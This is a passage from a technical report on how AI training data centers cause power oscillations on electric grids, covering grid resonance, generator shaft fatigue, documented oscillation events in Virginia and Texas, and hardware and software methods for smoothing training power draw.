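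Resonance also takes time to build. The oscillation approaches its full size as 1 − e^(−2πζf_m t), so a 0.25 Hz mode with 5% damping takes about 38 seconds to reach 95% of its full size. A normally cleared fault ends long before then, but a training job can keep driving the oscillation at nearly the same frequency for days.

### Why location matters as well as megawatts

An oscillation mode moves some parts of a grid more than others. In an oscillation between two regions, the generators at the far ends usually swing the most, and the frequency hardly changes at some point between them. A fluctuating load can strongly excite the mode from either end but has little effect near that point.

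Krajacic and colleagues simulated a long, narrow grid with 14 generators and calculated how strongly a load swing at each substation would move each generator. Swings at three substations in the same area had especially strong effects. The largest swing the grid could sustain was 62 MW either side of the average at one of these substations, 161 MW at another and 217 MW at the third. Each figure was about a third of the local demand, so a limit in megawatts that suits one site could be far too high a few substations away.

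A second data center can strengthen or weaken the voltage oscillation, depending on its location and timing. When two sites in the same area swung in step, the oscillation roughly doubled. When the second site ran half a cycle behind, the oscillation fell to about 3% of the single-site level. But when the second site was in a different area, swinging in step partly canceled the oscillation, because the grid's responses to the two loads were nearly opposite in timing. With the second site in a third area, swinging in step strengthened the oscillation again. Planners therefore need a grid model to tell whether two sites' effects add up, even when they know the sites swing in step.

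### Slow swings between regions

In an inter-area mode, the generators in one region speed up slightly while those in another slow down, and power swings back and forth over the lines between them. Modes of this kind in the Eastern Interconnection have been measured at 0.16 to 0.32 Hz, according to NERC figures that Chaudhary and colleagues cite. One cycle takes 3.1 to 6.3 seconds, which is also a common length for a training step. The Virginia training site that Dominion monitored cycled most often at 0.2 Hz, within the frequency range of these modes.

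The best measured precedent for power swings from a data center is an oscillation caused by a steam turbine in Florida in January 2019. The oscillation was 200 MW at 0.25 Hz and lasted 18 minutes. It still measured 50 MW in New England, at the other end of the Eastern Interconnection. The event shows that one source at the wrong frequency can disturb an entire interconnection.

The square-wave model gives a rough estimate of how large a training job would have to be to do the same. In that model, 100,000 H100 accelerators produce a fundamental swing of about 25 MW either side of the average. If the Florida figure is also measured from average to peak, matching it would take about 800,000 H100s, which draw about 620 MW at full power. If it is measured from top to bottom, half as many would be enough. Developers are planning sites larger than either. However, the one swing measured at a training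 site was several times smaller than the model predicts, so a real job would probably have to be larger than these estimates.

Chaudhary and colleagues turned this kind of estimate into a test that a grid operator could apply before a job starts. Their standard test model of New England has ten generators and a single inter-area mode at 0.6 Hz, in which nine generators swing against a tenth that represents New York. The job runs on 100,000 H100s, which spend 80% of each step computing. Each step lasts 1.67 seconds, matching the period of the mode. The test allows a frequency deviation of up to 50 millihertz (mHz), or 0.05 Hz.

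| Damping | Amplification | Deviation with 100,000 H100s | Largest job within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 16.7 | 74.8 mHz | 66,900 H100s |
| 5% | 10 | 44.9 mHz | 111,500 H100s |
| 10% | 5 | 22.4 mHz | 222,900 H100s |

With 3% damping, the deviation passes the limit 9.8 seconds after the job starts. Lengthening the step to 2.5 seconds would cut the peak deviation to 10.1 mHz without any new equipment. A step of about 3.3 seconds would bring the problem back, because the swing's component at twice the step frequency would then match the mode's frequency.

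The last column of the table comes from

N = 8π E ζ f_m Δf / (B² f₀ a).

Here Δf is the permitted deviation, f₀ is the normal frequency of 60 Hz, and a is the fundamental swing per accelerator, 249 watts. E₁ is the kinetic energy of the generators in the job's region and E₂ is that of the other generators, with E = E₁E₂ / (E₁ + E₂) and B = E₂ / (E₁ + E₂).

According to the paper, the slower modes of the real Eastern Interconnection would make the limit about three times tighter, but this is true only if the kinetic energy stays at the test model's 78 GW-s. If the interconnection instead has the 1,500 GW-s assumed earlier for illustration, split equally between two regions, with a mode at 0.25 Hz and 3% damping, the same formula allows about 950,000 H100s instead of 66,900. The grid's greater kinetic energy reduces the frequency deviation more than the slower mode increases it.

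In the two-region model, a larger grid does not reduce the power swing on the lines between regions, which is B/(2ζ) times the job's fundamental swing. At 3% damping, the 25 MW swing from 100,000 H100s becomes a 266 MW swing on those lines. The 2019 event suggests that real grids respond less strongly, since the Florida oscillation had shrunk to a quarter of its size by the time it reached New England. The comparison is loose, because the turbine may not have oscillated at exactly the grid's resonant frequency and other lines may have carried larger swings.

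### Larger models and weaker grids

*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) adds seven 1,000 MW data centers to a model of the western North American grid with 60.8 GW of demand. A fifth of each site's demand fluctuates, mostly because of one large training job that cycles at 0.5 to 1.5 Hz. In the simulation, the frequency at some generators swings by up to 0.2 Hz peak to peak, and by more than 0.4 Hz with half the inertia. By comparison, the loss of 3,800 MW in July 2026 moved the frequency of the Eastern Interconnection by less than 0.1 Hz.

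The model already had unstable modes at 0.85, 1.06 and 1.44 Hz before Ko and Zhu added any data centers, so these magnitudes are not forecasts. An unstable mode grows by itself after the slightest disturbance, and no operator could run a grid in that condition. The largest frequency swing was only about 0.1 Hz in a model of the northeastern grid, where the unstable modes were mostly below 0.5 Hz and thus further from the frequency of the training cycle. That grid was also smaller and had three data centers instead of seven.

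The comparisons between cases are more informative, though the unstable modes affect them too. When Ko and Zhu replaced seven conventional generators in the western model with renewable sources, inertia fell to its lowest level, but the oscillations were smaller than in the original case because the change had removed the mode near 1 Hz. For this kind of disturbance, the match between the frequencies of the power swings and the grid's modes mattered more than inertia. Spreading the data centers across the grid made the oscillations worse because the scattered sites excited several modes instead of one.

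Krajacic and colleagues found that a slow training cycle can excite a faster grid mode. In a test grid with a mode near 0.6 Hz, loads cycling at 0.2 Hz and 0.12 Hz set off large oscillations through their third and fifth harmonics, respectively. These oscillations were smaller than when the load cycled at the mode's own frequency. The mode's frequency also depended on the size of the load swing. The response was strongest at 0.621 Hz for a swing of 25 MW either side of the average, and at 0.571 Hz for 75 MW. An operator who tells a data center to avoid a frequency would therefore need to leave a margin around it.

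The simple amplification formula can also fail on a weak grid. In another of their simulations, a 150 MW data center made up a tenth of the demand at a substation with a weak connection to the rest of the grid. The oscillation mode had 24.5% damping, so the formula predicts an amplification of only about two. The grid withstood swings of up to 70 MW either side of the average, but at 80 MW the voltage collapsed. Doubling the strength of the connection prevented the collapse. The formula assumes that the response grows in proportion to the power swing, but on a weak grid the voltage can collapse before damping becomes the problem.

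### How fast swings twist a generator shaft

Above about 5 Hz, swings tend to stay close to their source, and the main concern is the shafts of nearby generators. A turbine and its generator are heavy masses joined by a long steel shaft that acts as a stiff spring. When demand near the generator rises, the electrical torque resisting its rotor rises at once, while the steam or water pushes on the turbine as before, so the shaft twists a little further until demand falls and it untwists.

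With one turbine and one generator, the frequency of this twisting is

f = (1/2π) √(K (1/J_t + 1/J_g)),

where K is the stiffness of the shaft and J_t and J_g are the rotational inertias of the turbine and generator. For a 60 MVA unit at the Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State, the formula gives 8.1 Hz, and for a 715 MVA unit at the same dam 6.3 Hz. Steam turbines often have several stages along one shaft and therefore several torsional modes.

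Repeated twisting can wear out a shaft that would withstand a single twist of the same size. Steel has an endurance limit, a level of alternating stress below which it can survive a practically unlimited number of cycles. Above that level, small cracks can form and grow. A shaft that twists 20 times a second goes through 1.7 million cycles a day, so a training job that pushed the stress above the limit could quickly use up the shaft's fatigue life.

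The steady torque that drives the generator reduces how much alternating stress the shaft can take. Engineers account for this with the Goodman relation,

1/n = τ_a / S_e + τ_m / S_u,

where τ_a is the alternating stress, τ_m the steady stress, S_e the endurance limit and S_u the stress at which the steel breaks. The safety factor n should stay above 1.

### The Grand Coulee calculations

*Assessing Risks of Hydro-Generator Shaft Fatigue from Data Center Load Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, applied this method to the two Grand Coulee units. Data centers in the laboratory's region have clustered near the Columbia River's dams. The simulation ran each generator at 80% of its rated power while a data center's demand oscillated exactly at the shaft's torsional frequency.

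| | Smaller unit | Larger unit |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 60 MVA | 715 MVA |
| Torsional frequency | 8.14 Hz | 6.26 Hz |
| Power swing at the generator | About 3 MW | About 50 MW |
| Steady stress | 31.4 MPa | 40.2 MPa |
| Alternating stress | 4.05 MPa | 6.8 MPa |
| Safety factor | 5.9 | 3.8 |

Both shafts were well within the safe region. Under the Goodman relation, the alternating stress in the larger unit would have to grow at least 3.8-fold before the safety factor fell to 1. If stress grows in proportion to the power swing, this would require a swing of at least 190 MW at the generator itself.

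The result is uncertain because the shaft data come from a 1979 study and may no longer describe the machines. The steel's properties are also assumed, because the actual materials are not public. Water around the turbine damps the twisting, but this effect is hard to estimate, and in a third simulated unit even a modest reduction in damping made the shaft respond much more strongly. Owners sometimes install lighter rotors when they refurbish a plant, and these can also reduce the damping and so increase the response.

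Chatterjee and colleagues separate the risk into how much of a swing reaches the generator and how strongly the shaft amplifies it. A data center that oscillates exactly at a shaft's torsional frequency may be harmless if it is electrically far away, because only part of the swing reaches the generator when there are several lines between them.

### Screening shafts with DC-TORQ

Steam and gas units usually have less damping than hydro units. *DC-TORQ* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast way to check them, using a formula that links a power swing at any substation to the torque in each section of each generator shaft. A scan of 565 frequencies took less than a second, whereas a detailed simulation of 101 frequencies took almost six hours. The two agreed closely in a ten-generator test grid with shaft data from three real units, but in a separate benchmark the formula overestimated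 the peak torque by about 20%.

The 13 torsional modes in the test grid lay between 19 and 30 Hz, with damping ratios (ζ) between 0.003% and 0.2%. Such modes amplify a push by a factor of 1/(2ζ), which here ranges from 250 to more than 16,000. A swing of 20 MW either side of the average, held at 22.39 Hz, produced an alternating torque of 3.4 pu peak to peak in one shaft, where 1 pu is normally the generator's rated torque. The torque took about 20 seconds to build up. The same 20 MW swing caused a maximum of 2.5 pu when the data center was at one substation and 11.5 pu when it was at another.

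Tang and colleagues then assumed an endurance limit of 0.1 pu either side of the average and calculated how much the data center's load could swing without exceeding it. At the most sensitive frequency, the load could swing by only 1.17 MW. Away from the torsional modes, the allowable swing rose to hundreds or thousands of megawatts. The assumed endurance limit may be strict for some machines, since the larger Grand Coulee unit had a safety factor of 3.8 at an alternating torque of 0.116 pu.

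ERCOT has proposed limiting power swings to 10 MW from peak to trough at all frequencies from 0.1 to 55 Hz, according to Tang and colleagues. In their test grid, this limit would allow swings about four times the safe size at the worst frequency and forbid harmless swings at most others. A limit that varies with frequency would match the physical risk more closely, but the operator would need shaft data for every nearby generator and would have to recalculate the limit when the grid changed.

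### How likely a match is

Very low damping makes these resonances both strong and narrow. For a mode with frequency f and damping ratio ζ, the band in which the response exceeds 71% of its peak is 2ζf wide. For the least damped mode in the DC-TORQ study, at 30 Hz, that is about 0.002 Hz, and the oscillation would need almost nine minutes to reach 95% of its full amplitude. A load whose frequency drifted even slightly would never produce the calculated torque. The mode at 22.39 Hz is easier to excite because its band is about 0.07 Hz wide.

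A training step that repeats once a second could reach such a mode only through a high harmonic. If the step length put the 22nd harmonic of the ideal square wave from 100,000 H100s exactly on 22.39 Hz, that harmonic would have an amplitude of 1.8 MW, above the 1.17 MW limit. But server power supplies prevent a facility's demand from changing in less than about 50 milliseconds. If each rise and fall takes that long, the amplitude drops to about 0.2 MW. Small variations in step length would reduce it further by spreading the harmonic over a range of frequencies.

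Faster ripple within the computing phase is a more direct threat because its own frequency, not just a harmonic, can fall in the torsional band. In Dominion's published record of a training site, the fastest bursts reached 7 Hz. That is close to the torsional frequencies of the Grand Coulee units and far below those of the steam and gas units in the DC-TORQ study. The measured ripple is therefore closest to the torsional modes of hydro units, which also tend to have the most damping.

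### Has any generator been damaged?

Cheerla and Yogarathnam's catalog of 19 field observations contains no documented case of a data center damaging a generator, and neither of the shaft studies describes one. This is only mildly reassuring, because fatigue develops slowly and out of sight, the largest training sites are new, and the catalog records how loads behaved rather than the results of later power station inspections.

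Tang and colleagues cite field experience in which oscillations on grids with inverter-based generation excited the torsional modes of thermal generators, and protective relays disconnected the machines. Oscillations from power electronics can therefore reach generator shafts through the grid, but for data centers this risk has been shown only in simulations.

### When the electronics oscillate by themselves

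Converter instability can arise in any large electronic load, including a cloud data center or a cryptocurrency mine, even when the servers draw constant power.

The cause lies in how power supplies hold their output steady. When the voltage falls, an ordinary heater draws less current, which helps the voltage recover. A power supply draws more to keep its power constant. Since I = P/V,

dI/dV = −P/V².

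Engineers call this negative resistance, and it reduces damping. The power supply's controls also take a few milliseconds to respond to a change. If the response comes at the wrong moment in the cycle, each correction makes the next deviation larger, and the oscillation grows until an equipment limit stops it.

*Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026) reduces these oscillations to a feedback loop whose strength is proportional to (Xi)², where X is the reactance of the grid connection and i is the current the load draws. Doubling the load makes the feedback four times as strong. An installation can therefore run without trouble for months, then start to oscillate when its owner switches on more equipment or when a nearby power station shuts down and leaves the connection weaker.

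### Inside a Meta data center

The earliest published case occurred inside a Meta facility. In 2017, instruments at a switchboard and a rack recorded extra voltage and current components at 49 and 71 Hz, each 11 Hz from the grid's 60 Hz, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. When such components combine with the 60 Hz voltage and current, power oscillates at the difference in frequency, so Fan and colleagues infer an 11 Hz power oscillation.

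According to Shah in *Data Center Power System Architectures and Modeling Considerations*, an oscillation at a data center began in 2018 and lasted until 2020. An investigation found that the main cause was the control loop that regulates the internal DC voltage of the server power supplies. Meta has since written specifications for its equipment's electrical impedance, which describes how current responds to voltage at each frequency. The measurements come from inside the facility, so they do not show whether the oscillation disturbed the grid.

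### Two hours at 14.7 Hz in Virginia

In one episode on Dominion's grid, oscillations from a data center affected the network outside it. *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center* (Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of substations that serve data centers through 115 kV lines. One summer night, staff at three substations reported flickering. The voltage was oscillating almost 15 times a second, by about 4% peak to peak at one substation.

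The oscillation began after four units of a nearby 267 MW hydro plant went offline at 2:05 a.m. The plant was an important source of fault current, so the local grid was weaker without it. The oscillation ended shortly after 3:58 a.m., when a STATCOM, an electronic device that supplies or absorbs reactive power, began to absorb 71 MVAR. Operators did not know how to respond while it lasted. They had no model of the data centers' equipment and could only guess at its control settings.

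Small voltage sags occurred once a second both before and during the episode, and each one disturbed the system slightly. By tracking the system's response, the engineers saw an oscillation at 10 to 11 Hz lose its damping and become the sustained one at 14.7 Hz. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, the data center's owner later confirmed that the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies caused the oscillation.

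The episode is the best-documented case of converter instability at a data center, with grid measurements, a plausible trigger and confirmation from the owner. The 0.40 Hz swings at another Dominion site had a different cause, the computing schedule.

### The 23 Hz oscillation in Texas

A larger oscillation in Texas in October 2024 came from a single load that had grown to about 330 MW over the previous week. On October 25, with no fault on the grid, the load suddenly dropped by around 300 MW. Its power was oscillating by 25 MW just before the drop. In tests a week later, the owner reproduced the oscillation, this time at 50 MW peak to peak. It appeared only when the load exceeded about 320 MW, and new firmware eliminated it.

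Fan and colleagues identify the source only as a large electronic load, a category that includes data centers and cryptocurrency mines. They also do not establish that the oscillation caused the 300 MW drop. If it did, a power swing led to a sudden load loss, and the event combined the two dangers that large computing loads pose.

Their feedback model explains why the oscillation depended on the size of the load, and a detailed simulation closely matched the recorded frequency and magnitude. But the team had no model from the load's owner, so they used one of a cryptocurrency-mining machine and adjusted its control settings to produce the oscillation. The feedback model also assumes a weak connection, with a reactance of 0.65 pu, although the real load was on a strong part of the grid. The match shows that the explanation is possible, and the firmware fix supports it, but neither proves that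 the real equipment had these settings.

Texas operators first put the oscillation's frequency at 7.5 Hz because their phasor measurements were too infrequent to capture the true value, which appeared only in higher-resolution records. The error matters because such an oscillation would endanger a shaft with a mode near 23 Hz but not one with a mode near 7 Hz. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) recommend also recording the full voltage and current waveforms, though storing and sending that much data continuously is difficult.

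### Where the mechanisms meet

Workload swings and converter instability can also act together. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) lists a case at a data center in the Midwest where 1 Hz disturbances repeatedly set off a natural oscillation in the equipment at about 11 Hz. *Dynamic Modeling of Data Center Computing Loads for Power System Studies* (2026) classifies the 1 Hz component as a forced oscillation.

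In such a case, limiting the 1 Hz power swings could also stop the 11 Hz oscillation, though better-damped controls would be a more lasting fix. An operator who saw only the 11 Hz component might look for a fault in the power electronics and miss the 1 Hz swings that triggered the oscillation.

### Flicker

Rapid voltage changes make lamps flicker, and people notice the flicker long before the changes endanger equipment. The flicker that staff saw in Virginia came from unstable power supplies, so it is not evidence that AI training causes flicker.

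The evidence on training loads comes from simulation. In *Grid-Forming E-STATCOMs for Stable Integration of Large-Scale Data Centers*, Bana, Zakkia and colleagues (2026) simulated a data center with about 40% of its load varying at 7 Hz. The standard index of short-term flicker rose to about 2.6, against a planning limit of 0.8. The team works for Hitachi Energy and was testing a device meant to remove the flicker. A site with a smaller swing or a stronger grid connection would cause less flicker. Studies of higher-frequency distortion from data centers also rely mostly on synthetic load profiles, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam.

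## How AI operators smooth the power draw of training

An operator can smooth a training job's power draw by making idle accelerators burn power, by slowing the job's starts and stops, or by storing energy during pauses and using it when computing resumes. Burning power needs no new equipment but wastes electricity. Storage wastes little but costs more to install, and a device can flatten only swings short enough for its capacity.

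### What utilities could ask for

How smooth a load must be depends on the grid around it. Choukse and colleagues propose that utilities set two kinds of limits. One would cap how fast power may rise and fall, in megawatts per second, and set a range within which it may vary freely. The other would name a critical frequency band, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz, and cap the share of the load's variation that may fall inside it, for example at 20%. Most of the power variation in the H100 job they measured fell within that band, so the job would exceed such a limit without smoothing.

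The cap in this example limits a share of the variation rather than a number of megawatts. If a device shrank every component of a swing equally, the share would stay the same. A utility would therefore also need a limit in megawatts, like the 10 MW ERCOT has proposed.

### Filler computation

During a communication pause, a second program on the same accelerator can multiply matrices whose results nobody uses, to keep power draw up. Timing is the hard part, because the program has to start before the power falls far and stop as soon as training needs the chip again.

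Firefly, a system built by Choukse and colleagues, reads a measure of chip activity every millisecond to decide when to run the filler. The reliable power counters on Nvidia's accelerators are too slow for this, because they take 100 ms to update and the filler has to start every 50 ms to counter a 20 Hz swing. Choukse and colleagues also decided against starting the filler from the software that handles communication, because power drops when several computing tasks end, not when an exchange begins. Since the activity measure does not distinguish the filler from training, Firefly has to pause the filler regularly to check whether training has resumed. Firefly could raise an accelerator's power to its thermal design power and slowed training by less than 5%, but it used a considerable number of the servers' ordinary processors.

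Oracle, which rents out accelerators, built a system that does not rely on the slow counters. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* explains that the system repeatedly sends the accelerator a tiny task and times how long it takes to return. The task returns within tens of microseconds if the chip is idle but has to queue if the chip is busy. A batch of 100 probes, each cut off after 25 microseconds, takes at most 2.5 ms, and the system reacts after about two batches. Because queueing time shows how busy a chip is but not how many watts it draws, Oracle calibrates the thresholds for each type of machine. The company says it validated the method on real training jobs, though the power trace it published comes from a synthetic workload.

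The largest published test took place at Meta, in a 150 MW data center with about 83,000 GB200 accelerators. Ardestani and colleagues first considered a filler that starts when training pauses. It would have required substantial changes to PyTorch, the software framework on which the training runs, and Meta's power readings were too slow to trigger it any other way. They chose a filler that continuously issues instructions to the chip's matrix units. It keeps its data in registers, the small stores next to those units, so it takes no memory bandwidth from the training job. The filler also times its own instructions and gives way when they slow past a set threshold, a sign that the training job is competing for the same unit.

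This program draws nearly 800 W on an otherwise idle GB200. According to the paper, it slowed training by less than 3% and completely removed the training pulses on a cluster that spanned the whole region. However, Meta's routine rack readings are one-second averages. If the result is based on those readings, faster ripple could have gone undetected.

The paper gives no figure for the wasted energy. As a rough estimate, if the filler adds 600 W to each of 83,000 accelerators for a fifth of the time, it uses 10 MW on average, which costs about $9 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At a 1,000 MW site, the cost would be about $58 million a year. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) also puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars a year for a site of that size.

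The slowdown may cost more than the electricity. A 3% slowdown across 83,000 accelerators is equivalent to leaving about 2,500 of them idle. At the price Jensen and colleagues use, $3.7 million for a rack of 72, that is $128 million of hardware. So operators have good reason to accept some wasted power if it keeps the training job at full speed.

Cloud customers usually control their accelerators directly, so the provider needs their cooperation to run a filler program alongside a training job. The filler program may also need new settings when the training job changes.

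### Staggering work and slowing the ramps

Operators can limit the jump in power demand at the start of a job by starting the accelerators in groups. If a 100 MW job starts in ten groups, one minute apart, demand rises by about 10 MW a minute, which a fast gas turbine can follow. Synchronous training cannot begin until the last group is ready, so the other groups wait for up to nine minutes. This delay hardly matters if it happens once in a run of several months. If the job crashed and restarted twice a day, the delays would take up a little over 1% of the computing time.

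Staggering reduces the swings within a job much less, because all the accelerators have to exchange results at the same time. Running two separate jobs half a cycle apart would cancel only part of their swings. Some scheduling software fills idle gaps with useful work from the same job or another one. Jensen and colleagues consider this helpful but note that it doesn't guarantee a limit on swings at the grid connection, since checkpoints and faults still cause sudden drops in power.

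Choukse and colleagues urge AI developers to explore less synchronous training methods that reduce the swings without slowing the model's progress.

### Power floors in the chip

Nvidia built power smoothing into the GB200. The operator sets how fast each accelerator's power may rise and fall, the minimum power it draws while a job is running, and how long it stays at that minimum after the work stops. The chip's power controller enforces these settings, so they work without a second program or the customer's help.

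Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on real GB200s with an artificial square-wave load and a floor at 65% of thermal design power. They then simulated its effect on an actual training job by applying a 90% floor to the power readings from the H100 job. In the simulation, the job's energy use rose by 10.5%. For a job that draws 100 MW, that increase would cost about $9 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

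Even with this floor, power can vary by 20% of the thermal design power, because the GB200's floor cannot be set above 90% and its brief peaks can reach at least 110%. On a 100 MW job, that is a swing of about 20 MW, twice ERCOT's proposed limit. Choukse and colleagues suggest adding filler software where a utility wants a smaller swing.

The feature also wears out, and the GB200 has a counter that tracks the feature's remaining life. Choukse and colleagues consider the expected life reasonable for an accelerator that typically serves five years. Oracle, however, writes that the smoothing built into some newer Nvidia racks lasts only one to two years, depending on use. A life that short would force an operator to ration the feature or replace hardware early.

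### Capacitors in the rack

The next generation, the GB300, stores some energy instead of burning all of it. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a rack power supply with capacitors that fill about half its volume and store 65 joules per accelerator. They charge when the chips pause and discharge when the chips compute.

The square-wave model shows how far 65 joules go. Suppose an accelerator's power swings by ΔP and it computes for a share d of each step of length T. To hold the grid draw at its average, the capacitors have to absorb d × ΔP throughout a pause that lasts (1 − d)T. The energy they need is

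E = ΔP × d(1 − d) × T.

For a swing of 1 kW and d = 0.8, 65 joules of capacitor storage per accelerator can smooth steps of up to 0.4 seconds, or cycles faster than about 2.5 Hz. Smoothing the 0.4 Hz cycle that Dominion recorded would take 400 joules per accelerator.

When Nvidia measured one power shelf in a GB200 rack training a language model, the new power supply cut peak demand on the grid side by 30% and removed most of the rapid variation. Lower peaks also let owners fit more racks into the same power allocation, which gives them a reason to buy the equipment even if no utility requires it. Santiago Grijalva, an engineering professor at Georgia Tech, told Utility Dive that the power supply was "a moderate big deal" because Nvidia dominates the market, but noted that it works only in the company's high-end systems.

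The successor, Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 400 joules per accelerator, and its chips continuously track how full the capacitors are. Nvidia says this cuts peak current by up to 25%. By the same formula, 400 joules is just enough to flatten a 1 kW swing at 0.4 Hz. At 0.2 Hz, the most common frequency at the Virginia training site, the same swing needs 800 joules. A Vera Rubin rack draws about 3 kW per accelerator, so its swings could well exceed 1 kW. Unless a power floor absorbs the rest, part of the 0.2 Hz swing will still reach the grid.

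Capacitors store far too little energy to smooth the start and end of a job. Lowering one accelerator's draw evenly from 2 kW to zero over a minute takes 60,000 joules, 150 times what Vera Rubin stores per accelerator. When a job starts, the GB300's controller instead raises a cap on each accelerator's power in steps. When the work stops, a special circuit in the accelerator keeps drawing power in case the job resumes, then reduces its draw slowly enough for the grid to adjust.

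### A battery for each rack

Jensen and colleagues designed EasyRider to smooth both slow and fast power swings without wasting energy. It sits between a rack and the building's power distribution. A filter of coils and capacitors removes variation faster than about 4 Hz, and a battery smooths slower variation. Hardware sensors control the battery directly, because measurements that pass through software can arrive up to a second late.

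The control rule makes the grid draw P_g follow the rack's draw P_r gradually:

dP_g/dt = β(P_r − P_g).

The prototype uses β = 0.1 per second, so the grid draw can never change by more than 10% of the rack's rating per second. After a sudden drop in the rack's load, the grid draw moves 63% of the way to the new level in 10 seconds and 95% in 30.

The same rule determines how much of a repeating swing gets through. At a frequency f, the remaining share is

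1 / √(1 + (2πf/β)²).

About 6% of a swing at 0.25 Hz would remain, so the 25 MW swing from the earlier example of 100,000 H100s would shrink to 1.6 MW if every rack had such a unit. But a third of a swing at 0.045 Hz would remain. The deepest dips in the H100 trace came at about that frequency, which is slow enough for ordinary generator controls to follow at least in part.

Jensen and colleagues built and tested only one 10 kW unit, less than a tenth of what a modern AI rack draws, by replaying recorded power traces through it. The unit stayed within its ramp limit throughout and kept all power variation faster than 2 Hz below the target. On a trace from an old server with two accelerators, it used 19% less energy than filler software. The saving would probably be smaller on a long job, because the test was short and included about 41 seconds of warm-up for the filler.

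The materials cost $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. At that price, equipping a 100 MW job would cost $35 million, roughly the cost of the electricity that the simulated 90% power floor would waste in four years. Mass production could lower the price, but installation and maintenance would add to it.

Jensen and colleagues have modeled the battery's lifespan but not tested it. In their model, an H100 job would take about 60 years to wear the battery down to 80% of its original capacity, and a job with deeper and more frequent swings would take about a decade. The battery lasts this long because each smoothing event uses less than 1% of the energy it stores. It has to be that large because it needs enough cells to deliver the rack's full swing in power.

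### How the methods compare

Choukse and colleagues rated the main options as follows:

| | Filler software | Power floor in the chip | Rack storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Medium | High | High |
| Training performance | Medium | Medium | High |
| Extra energy | High | High | Low |
| Cost | Medium | Low | High |
| Ability to meet the strictest limits | High | Medium | High |
| Dependence on the AI developer | High | Medium | Low |
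| Lifetime | High | Medium | High |

Engineers at three companies, one of which sells the chip feature, based the ratings on their judgment, not on a common test. Still, the measurements from Meta and the EasyRider prototype mostly agree with the table. A power floor is cheap only in equipment, and the electricity it uses could cost more than rack storage within a few years.

Choukse and colleagues recommend combining the methods. Rack storage would absorb the power swings in every training step, while the chips would limit how fast power rises at the start of a job and falls at the end. The chips would also smooth the swings whenever the storage was full or empty. To do this, they need data on the storage's charge level, which Vera Rubin's design now provides.

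### How large a battery has to be

Suppose a 100 MW job stops at once and the utility wants the site's demand to fall evenly to zero over 60 seconds. A battery has to absorb the difference between the two, which starts at 100 MW and shrinks to nothing. The energy is the area of a triangle:

E = ½ × 100 MW × 60 s = 3,000 MJ, or about 0.83 MWh.

A slower ramp needs more battery storage. If the local generators can change their output by only 10 to 20 MW a minute, the ramp has to last five to ten minutes and the battery has to absorb 4.2 to 8.3 MWh.

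An operator would have to buy a larger battery than these figures suggest, because the power it must accept determines its size, as in EasyRider. In the first instant, the battery must charge at the full 100 MW. A 0.83 MWh battery would be full after 30 seconds at that rate, and few batteries can charge that fast. A battery that takes an hour to fill would need a capacity of 100 MWh to accept 100 MW, which is 120 times the energy in the calculation.

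Smoothing every training step also puts heavy wear on a small battery. If power swings by 50 MW every 2.5 seconds, with computing for 80% of the time, each cycle moves only 20 MJ (5.6 kWh) in and out of the battery, but the 34,560 cycles in a day move 192 MWh. A 0.83 MWh battery would go through the equivalent of 230 full charges a day and could reach 5,000 in about three weeks, while a 100 MWh battery would go through about two a day. Shallow cycles do less damage than full ones, so the small battery would last longer than it would if it went through that many actual full charges. An operator would still want either many more cells or supercapacitors, which tolerate far more cycles but store much less energy.

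The battery must also be partly charged beforehand, with enough free capacity to absorb the surplus from a crash and enough stored energy to cover a sudden start. Mughees and colleagues conclude that storage helps most when its operator prepares it before a change in load, since demand can change faster than generators and the network respond. Losses and small control errors make the charge drift. After a few hours without correction, the charge in EasyRider's battery had drifted from 50% to 62%, and its controller took about 20 minutes to bring it back.

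### Site batteries in use

xAI chose Megapacks, the large batteries that Tesla makes for power grids, for its training site in Memphis, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. A battery at this level smooths the whole site's demand and can take over ramps that are too long for the racks. Jensen and colleagues object that it leaves the site's internal wiring exposed to the swings, that owners have to buy it for the expected peak before the racks arrive, and that one failure can expose the grid to the full swing. If a single EasyRider unit fails, only one rack goes unsmoothed.

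Nvidia's position on site batteries has shifted somewhat. When it introduced Vera Rubin, it wrote that the new racks eliminate the need for "massive battery packs" to handle large power swings. In June 2026, Nvidia's *Designing Production-Ready Battery Energy Storage Systems for AI Factories* called site batteries essential infrastructure that should absorb any fluctuations the racks don't smooth. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the first applies only to swings that last about a second. Site batteries can also do other jobs, such as supporting the site during faults and reducing its demand when power is scarce, but Nvidia warns that these jobs compete for the same stored energy. It adds that few site batteries have done such work long enough to establish performance benchmarks.

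Nvidia's *BESS Self-Qualification Guidelines* (2026) set out twelve tests for battery makers. One checks whether the controls keep the charge from drifting while the battery does several jobs at once, and a manufacturer is not allowed to pass it simply by installing a larger battery. Another uses a computer model to check how the battery responds to power ramps like those of AI workloads. Passing all twelve does not show that the whole site will be stable, because the tests cover the battery only up to its terminals.

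A grid-interactive UPS lets a data center use its backup batteries even while the grid voltage is normal. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its response time as 0.5 to 10 seconds when supporting grid frequency. That is fast enough to soften the change in power when a job starts or ends, but too slow for most of the swings within a training step. The review concludes that effective smoothing needs coordinated storage at every level, from the chip to the grid connection.

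### Equipment on the grid side

A utility or site owner can also install a synchronous condenser at the grid connection. This is a large generator without a turbine, which spins freely and supplies inertia, reactive power and fault current. It can release little of its stored energy to smooth a training site's power swings. A 100 MVA machine might hold 200 MJ in its rotor, but it releases only about 4 MJ if the grid's frequency falls by 1%, which is already a severe disturbance. That would cover a 100 MW swing for 0.04 seconds.

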